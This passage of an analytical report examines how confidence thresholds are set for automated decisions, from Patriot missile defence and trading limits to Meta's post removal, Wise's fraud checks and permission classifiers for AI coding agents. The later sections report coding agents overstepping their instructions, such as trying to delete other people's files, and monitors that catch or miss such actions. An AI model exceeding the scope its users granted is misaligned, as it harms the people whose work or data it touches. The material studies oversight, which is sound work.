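White wants commanders to fill part of this gap by deciding how confident a system must be before it acts, which he calls placing people "before the loop". He argues that they should demand near certainty in an ambiguous crisis, where a mistaken shot could start a war, and accept less in fast defensive fighting, where hesitation can be fatal.

This changes the threshold in advance, in the direction the formula recommends. By the same formula, requiring 99% certainty before firing makes sense if a mistaken shot is 99 times as bad as letting a real missile through, and requiring 20% makes sense if letting it through is four times as bad as a mistaken shot. A commander who asks for "near certainty" without working this out may be accepting more risk to the ship than intended.

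The confidence figure also has to be right. Suppose engineers calibrate a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, and it reports 99% confidence that a track is a missile. In a war with 4,500 friendly flights for every missile, the same evidence would mean only about a 2% probability that the track is a missile. This calculation simplifies by treating each flight as one case to classify, but it shows how a threshold that looks strict can be very loose. Software that learns from examples may also be trained on examples from the wrong place. According to ARI, the image recognition in Maven, an American military AI system, was of little use in Ukraine at first because its training images came from Afghanistan.

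A higher threshold might not have saved the Tornado. The aircraft met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so a score based on those criteria could well have been high. The remedy was to change the criteria, or to add information from outside the system, such as flight plans.

An enemy can also exploit a threshold by deliberately triggering it or staying below it. White warns that attackers could feed a system false signals to provoke a predictable response. If a Tornado could match the pattern of a missile by accident, an enemy could probably match it on purpose with a decoy. In a crisis, an attacker who knows that the defenders require near certainty before firing has good reason to imitate an airliner. White recommends teams that try to fool their own side's systems, which could expose some of these weaknesses before an enemy does.

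His other safeguard is to make restraint the default when a system is uncertain. He fears that two automated forces could escalate faster than leaders can react, much as trading algorithms reacted to one another in the Flash Crash of 2010. This default is sensible for a system that might strike first, but doing nothing may be the worst choice for a ship with a missile 15 seconds away.

A preset confidence level also stays in force until someone changes it. Commanders could attach an expiry time to every lowered threshold, so that the system returns to the stricter setting unless someone renews the change. White does not propose this, but it would have suited Tehran in 2020, where a warning about cruise missiles should have lapsed if none arrived. However, the lowered threshold could expire in the middle of an attack.

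### Human judgment before the launch

Deveraux thinks that the debate concentrates too much on the last seconds before a strike. In his view, people always control an autonomous weapon, because they design it, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. Whether someone is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. He would have the Pentagon define what good judgment requires at each stage, under four headings:

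- *Certification*: the people who plan for and use these weapons must have special training.
- *Authority*: a commander may release a weapon after a proper planning process with trained staff.
- *Restrictions*: each mission has limits on targets and situations, which staff work through with a checklist.
- *Accountability*: after an unintended engagement, the military must investigate and pass on what it learns.

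The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have formally met much of Deveraux's framework. The British inquiry considered them fully trained, they had authority to fire in self-defence, and investigators examined the accident afterwards. A checklist would have helped only if someone had asked whether a friendly aircraft could meet the criteria for an enemy missile. The framework covers the right stages, but the quality of the answers at each stage matters more than whether an answer exists.

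Of his proposals, the Patriot record best supports sharing lessons, since testers had found the classification errors before the war but crews did not learn of them. He suggests a reporting database like the one the military uses for aviation safety. It could also collect near misses and correct interventions, which would supply some of the missing counts. His warning against keeping release authority too high in the chain of command also fits what happened after the F/A-18 accident, when Patriot crews needed Air Force permission and so could not respond in time.

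The claim that people are always in control is less helpful, because it would also be true of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, and of a landmine. Deveraux is right that responsibility extends back to the planners, but someone also needs to be able to notice when the plan no longer fits the situation.

### Five seconds to decide

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. Systems that must respond faster, such as devices that protect vehicles from incoming rockets within milliseconds, would be exempt.

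The figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not form even a basic understanding of the situation, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. Other research found that ten-second delays in position updates made it harder for soldiers to tell friend from foe, so ARI treats ten seconds as a point where waiting does real harm. Driving may be a poor guide to missile defence, because a driver can look at the road, while a Patriot operator sees a symbol that the software has already labelled.

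Having more than five seconds did not prevent the earlier accidents. The captain of the *Vincennes* had about four minutes, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute by the British account. ARI presents five seconds as a minimum and accepts that it might not have saved the Tornado. A pause is useful only if the person has something to check during it, such as a flight plan or a second sensor of a different kind.

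In Hawley's version of the F/A-18 accident, however, a pause might have prevented the launch. The tactical director did not know that his order would fire a missile. If the system had clearly announced that it would launch in five seconds, he would have known and could have cancelled.

But ARI's proposed exemption for systems that intercept incoming munitions might remove the pause in this kind of case. In both Patriot accidents, the system had either mistaken an aircraft for a munition or reported a munition that did not exist. If the pause depends on the system's own classification, a mistaken classification also removes the opportunity to correct it. Congress could instead base the exemption on something that does not depend on that classification. For example, it could exempt a vehicle's defences against rockets at very short range, but require a separate decision each time a commander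 turned off the pause on a long-range system.

The main objection is that an enemy without such a rule would be faster. White describes a long-standing view among strategists that the side that knows and acts faster will have a lasting advantage, and ARI concedes that a five-second pause would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that engage at machine speed. If a ship detects a missile 17 seconds before impact, the pause takes up about 30% of that time. The objection is much weaker for an attack on a building or a parked vehicle, which will usually still be there five seconds later. ARI quotes Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, who thinks people could keep authorising targets in many applications without much delay.

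The 2003 record cannot show how much speed helps, because it has no comparison between forces with and without a human check. It does show that acting quickly on a wrong classification causes harm. A battery that shoots down one of its own side's aircraft also wastes an interceptor, and may then lose its permission to fire at all.

### Allies with different thresholds

Members of an alliance such as NATO may defend the same airspace with different thresholds. One country might require a person to approve every shot, while its neighbour leaves its batteries in automatic mode. In Iraq, up to 22 of the 62 Patriot units belonged to four of America's coalition partners. British pilots had to fly past batteries using American criteria that the British inquiry considered too broad.

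A country cannot protect its pilots just by being strict with its own systems. Suppose two allies' systems cover the same route, and one wrongly engages one friendly flight in 100,000 while the other wrongly engages one in 10,000. The combined risk is about one in 9,100. If the stricter ally improves to one in a million, the combined risk is still about one in 9,900, because nearly all of it comes from the other ally's system.

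Attacks are most likely to be missed by the system that requires the most certainty before firing. If one ally requires near certainty, an enemy who knows this can send missiles through that ally's sector. Using one threshold for all the allies would reduce both problems, but they may disagree about how bad each kind of error is. A country whose cities are within range of the missiles may reasonably accept more false alarms than one that mainly contributes aircraft.

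Allies can reduce the danger without agreeing on a threshold. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the encrypted identification equipment, which had performed very poorly in the war, and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. British reviewers wanted every aircraft to test its identification equipment with a ground station or other controller after take-off. Planners also need to know where an ally's batteries are and what will make them fire. The British inquiry thought the Tornado might have taken a different route home if the people who wrote the procedures had considered the reach of the Patriot missiles.

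## The record of markets, online platforms and software agents

Armed forces keep most of their thresholds secret. Trading firms, social networks and software companies also set thresholds for machines that act too fast for people to review, and some of their numbers are public, usually because a regulator or reporter published them after something went wrong.

### Limits on trading

People choose the settings for automated trading controls in advance. A trading firm's software checks each order before sending it to the exchange. A *hard limit* blocks an order that is too large, and the trader cannot override it, while a *soft limit* shows a warning that the trader can dismiss. A *kill switch* cancels a firm's open orders and stops new ones. Exchanges also use *trading halts*, which stop trading for a few seconds or minutes when a price moves too far too fast.

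In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a person set a trading program to sell regardless of price. A fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth $4.1 billion. The trader could have managed the sale personally but used a program instead. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but in a panic it can mean that traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. The program would then sell faster as real buyers disappeared.

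According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program started at 2:32 p.m. and had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's automatic halt stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The program kept going until 2:51, selling the other 40,000 or so contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before. Share indices that were already down 4% had lost a further 5–6% within minutes, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

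The halt lasted five seconds, as long as the pause ARI wants before a machine's lethal engagement, but unlike that pause it didn't require anyone to make a judgment. It gave buyers time to place orders, which could work even if nobody understood what had gone wrong. The timing makes it likely that the halt caused the recovery, though a single case cannot prove it.

### When many halts come at once

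In June 2010 the SEC, which regulates American share markets, approved a trial rule that paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved sharply within five minutes. In May 2012 it approved a replacement called *limit up-limit down*, which prevents trades too far from a stock's recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the limit.

These rules were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower after a global sell-off. Between 9:30 and 9:45, over a fifth of the shares in the S&P 500 and over two fifths of those in the NASDAQ-100, an index of large technology and other companies, fell at some point to at least 10% below the previous day's close, according to an SEC study quoted in The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange also opened late because staff were opening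 them by hand while trying to make sense of the prices.

Many of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, whose shares represent a basket of other shares. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that some of these funds traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings. Traders have trouble pricing a fund when they cannot get prices for the shares in its basket, so a late opening or a halt in one security can deter buyers of another. The SEC study named the halts as a possible cause of the volatility they were meant to reduce.

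Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that halts in these funds followed a jump in trading volume and a withdrawal of buyers and sellers willing to quote prices. Funds that normally moved with the S&P 500 were more likely to halt. This suggests a problem with the threshold, which may not distinguish trouble in one security from a fall across the market. A 10% fall in one stock on a quiet day is probably an error or a panic, but the same fall on a day when everything is falling may be the new price.

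The exchanges later revised the rules. SEC documents mention a tenth amendment, which changed how the starting price for the limits is calculated, and a twelfth, approved in January 2017.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

The best documented case in which some limits worked and others failed is a trading error at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022. Two British regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million and described the error in detail in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

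A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units. Each unit of the index was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader then looked at a field that normally shows the total value. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale.

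At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Hard limits triggered 65 of them and soft limits triggered the rest. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click. A final window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The table traces the amounts involved.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
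| Basket entered at 08:54 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits on single stocks | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system on arrival | $7 billion |
| Suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold by 09:10:30 | $1.4 billion |

The trading program had spread the sale over the whole day, which also limited the damage. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

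People had chosen almost every setting that mattered years before. The hard limit on each stock was $2 billion, which the FCA considered too high to be effective. The whole basket had a soft limit of $100 million, but without the data feed the warning could not show the basket's value. A hard limit on the basket would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had been using one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but nobody had introduced it in London.

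Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved too far from its level when the order began. In March 2020, when the pandemic had made larger price moves normal, staff reasonably raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. But nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years, and on the day of the error the control suspended only eight orders.

The people watching the system did little better. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. It telephoned other desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team did not send an email until 09:31. The trader noticed the problem first, at 09:07, on a screen showing the desk's overall risk, but needed several attempts to cancel the order. At the average rate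 of sale, about $350 million more in unwanted sales went through during the three and a half minutes this took.

Citigroup had received warnings before. In a 2018 incident that cost it $2.7 million, staff saw an alert too late, partly because the monitoring system did not rank alerts by size. The PRA had also criticised its trading controls repeatedly.

After the 2022 error, the bank made changes that would have been just as easy a month earlier. It cut the limit on single stocks to $250 million within three days, returned the price control to 5% within four and added the missing basket limit within eleven.

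### Meta's changes to automatic removal

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses software that estimates how likely a post or comment is to break its rules and acts when the estimate passes a threshold. Offensive material surged after the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta lowered the threshold from 80% to 40% in the region. This worked well enough in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but not in the Palestinian areas, where Meta then lowered it to 25%.

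If the estimates are accurate, a threshold of 80% makes sense when a wrongful removal is four times as bad as leaving a harmful comment up. A threshold of 40% makes sense when it is two thirds as bad, and 25% when it is one third as bad. Three quarters of the comments just above the 25% threshold would be harmless.

If the software's estimates were calibrated, a surge in harmful comments would not by itself justify a lower threshold. Lowering it could still have made sense if Meta had decided that harmful comments had become more dangerous, which is plausible in a war. The estimates may also have been too low, since Ynetnews says the software struggled with Hebrew and the Palestinian dialect of Arabic. But if the software was also worse at telling harmful comments from harmless ones, it would have removed many more harmless ones at the lower threshold.

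Meta said that Palestinian users posted more comments that broke the rules, and that it therefore needed a lower threshold to match the results elsewhere. Some of its Muslim employees objected that this treated people unequally. Both can be right, because a company that aims for similar amounts of harmful material across groups may have to apply different thresholds when one group breaks the rules more often. A person in the group with the lower threshold is then more likely to lose a harmless comment.

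*Al-Shifa Hospital*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, describes one such loss. Software removed a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike at or near the Gaza hospital. The user appealed, and Meta's system rejected the appeal automatically because its classifiers were highly confident that the video broke the rules. An appeal decided by the same kind of software adds no new information. Meta restored the video, with a warning screen, only after the Board took up the case. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but not the removal of material that raises awareness of possible war crimes. Meta had meant the lower thresholds to be temporary, but it had not restored the old ones by 11 December, two months after the October attack.

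In January 2025, by contrast, Meta announced that its systems would need "a much higher degree of confidence" before removing content (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It also decided to act on less serious violations only when a user reported them, and to require agreement between several reviewers more often.

The effects of either change are hard to measure. Human Rights Watch (2023) collected 1,050 cases of what it considered censorship, from over 60 countries, and said they were not necessarily representative. The cases show that wrongful removals happened, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar posts stayed up or how many removals were correct.

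Comparing totals before and after would not isolate the effect of Meta's threshold changes. In October 2023, a war changed what people were posting in the same week that Meta changed the threshold. In 2025, Meta changed the threshold, the reporting rule and the review process together, so a fall in wrongful removals could come from any of them. Meta could measure the threshold's effect much better by taking a random sample of posts that scored between the old and new thresholds, the only posts the change directly affects, and having people judge them without seeing the scores. To learn how users react, Meta would need to keep the old threshold for a random group of them.

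### Letting staff choose fraud thresholds

Wise, a money-transfer company, gives its staff a tool for setting the scores at which it holds a payment as possible fraud. Wise's *Human-in-the-Loop Threshold Management System for Machine Learning Models* explains that different groups of customers need different thresholds. With 20 groups and 400 settings for each, nobody could compare all the combinations by hand.

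Staff instead enter what they want in ordinary terms, such as a maximum number of payments suspended per day or a minimum share of fraud caught in a risky group. The software calculates the best thresholds for several sets of requirements and shows the results side by side. Staff choose one and activate it with a click, and the software records every run.

This is close to the division of work that the laboratory experiments suggest, but Wise's account describes a product and gives no figures for fraud caught or legitimate payments delayed. The comparisons also use past payments, so they cannot show how fraudsters will respond to the new settings.

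### How often people approve what an agent proposes

Software agents raise a similar problem, since an agent may propose hundreds of commands a day and someone must decide which need permission. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that the command's agents currently work with a human in the loop. Staff watch them perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said this adjustment was happening "daily and weekly".

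Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, each daily check-in would cover about three months of an officer's work. The command has published no error rates, so it is unclear how closely anyone can inspect that much output or what evidence the board needs before releasing an agent.

More is known about coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after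 50 or more requests, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved, and missed only six that the testers caught. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were working on somebody else's project, and people may take more care with their own. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But the gap is so large that neither point seems likely to reverse it.

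In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans. The software prompts a person only if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, or if the agent requests it. Anthropic still advises people to personally check high-stakes changes to live systems.

OpenAI has a comparable system for its agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The first agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. As in the two-threshold policy, people see only a small share of cases, but here they come from the refused actions rather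 than the uncertain ones. In tests with artificial examples of agents overstepping their instructions, the reviewer stopped 90.3%.

Many experienced users of AI agents had stopped approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from being in the loop (approving each action) to being on the loop (monitoring and stepping in), and the interruptions show that at least some of them were still watching.

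### How strict the classifier should be

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an earlier version set its threshold. A quick check, told to block when in doubt, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check then reconsidered the actions the quick one had blocked. Together they blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The same conversion as before gives a rise in d′ from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the slower check improved the detector as well as moving its threshold. However, the miss rates come from only 52 real cases.

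If one in 1,000 of the actions that reach this classifier were dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions it would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks would be mistakes, but a mistaken block usually does little harm because the agent tries another way. This is a reason to make the classifier stricter than a system that interrupts a person every time it flags an action.

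A threshold cannot make up for an unstated rule. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three agents tasks such as deleting old files. Sometimes an agent tried to delete someone else's files when the request had not said whose files it could delete. The permission classifiers approved most of these actions. The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could change, and resubmitted the same actions.

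| Product | Forbidden actions approved: original request | With the limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold cannot achieve. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The added sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, and a hurried user would probably write worse ones. Even so, the results are strong evidence that brief instructions from a person beforehand can help more than approval afterwards.

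These results also explain why Claude Code's classifier looks much worse here than in Anthropic's experiment. The classifier can recognise a clearly dangerous command from the command alone, but a command to delete a colleague's old file looks the same as one to delete the user's own.

Stronger models did not consistently help. With one of them, Claude Code's misses fell from ten in 24 to one, but only because the model refused to answer and the software blocks an action when it gets no answer. With the same model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

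### Who decides, and what can be undone

The table compares these systems on who sets the threshold, how soon anyone notices an error and what people can reverse.

| System | Who sets the threshold | When errors show | What people can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading limits | The firm, under a regulator's rules | Often within minutes | The limit within days; completed trades usually only at a cost |
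| Removal of posts | The platform | When a user appeals, if at all | The threshold and the removal, but the post may have lost its audience |
| Fraud checks at Wise | Staff, within company and legal limits | Held payments soon; missed fraud often later | The threshold with a click; stolen money perhaps never |
| Coding agents | The developer, with rules added by users | From seconds to months | The setting at once; most actions, but not all |

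The people affected by a threshold's errors often cannot change it. A Citigroup trader could not change the hard limits, which is sensible because they exist to stop the trader. But Instagram users in Gaza could not change Meta's threshold either, and they might reasonably have weighed the two kinds of error differently. Users of coding agents have the most control, and many use it to remove checks. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about a kind of command.

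Markets give the quickest feedback, because a mistaken sale moves prices that everyone can see. But Citigroup's staff saw the fall and took several minutes to connect it with their own firm. A wrongly deleted file may go unnoticed until someone needs it. Only 0.8% of agents' actions in Anthropic's data appeared irreversible, so a loose threshold is acceptable for most work if the system handles the irreversible actions separately.

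Nearly all these settings were easy to change back, but people often left them in place. Citigroup's price control stayed at its pandemic setting for 26 months. An expiry date on that setting would have posed little risk to the bank. At worst, the control would have returned to 5% and suspended more orders, which staff had the authority to release.
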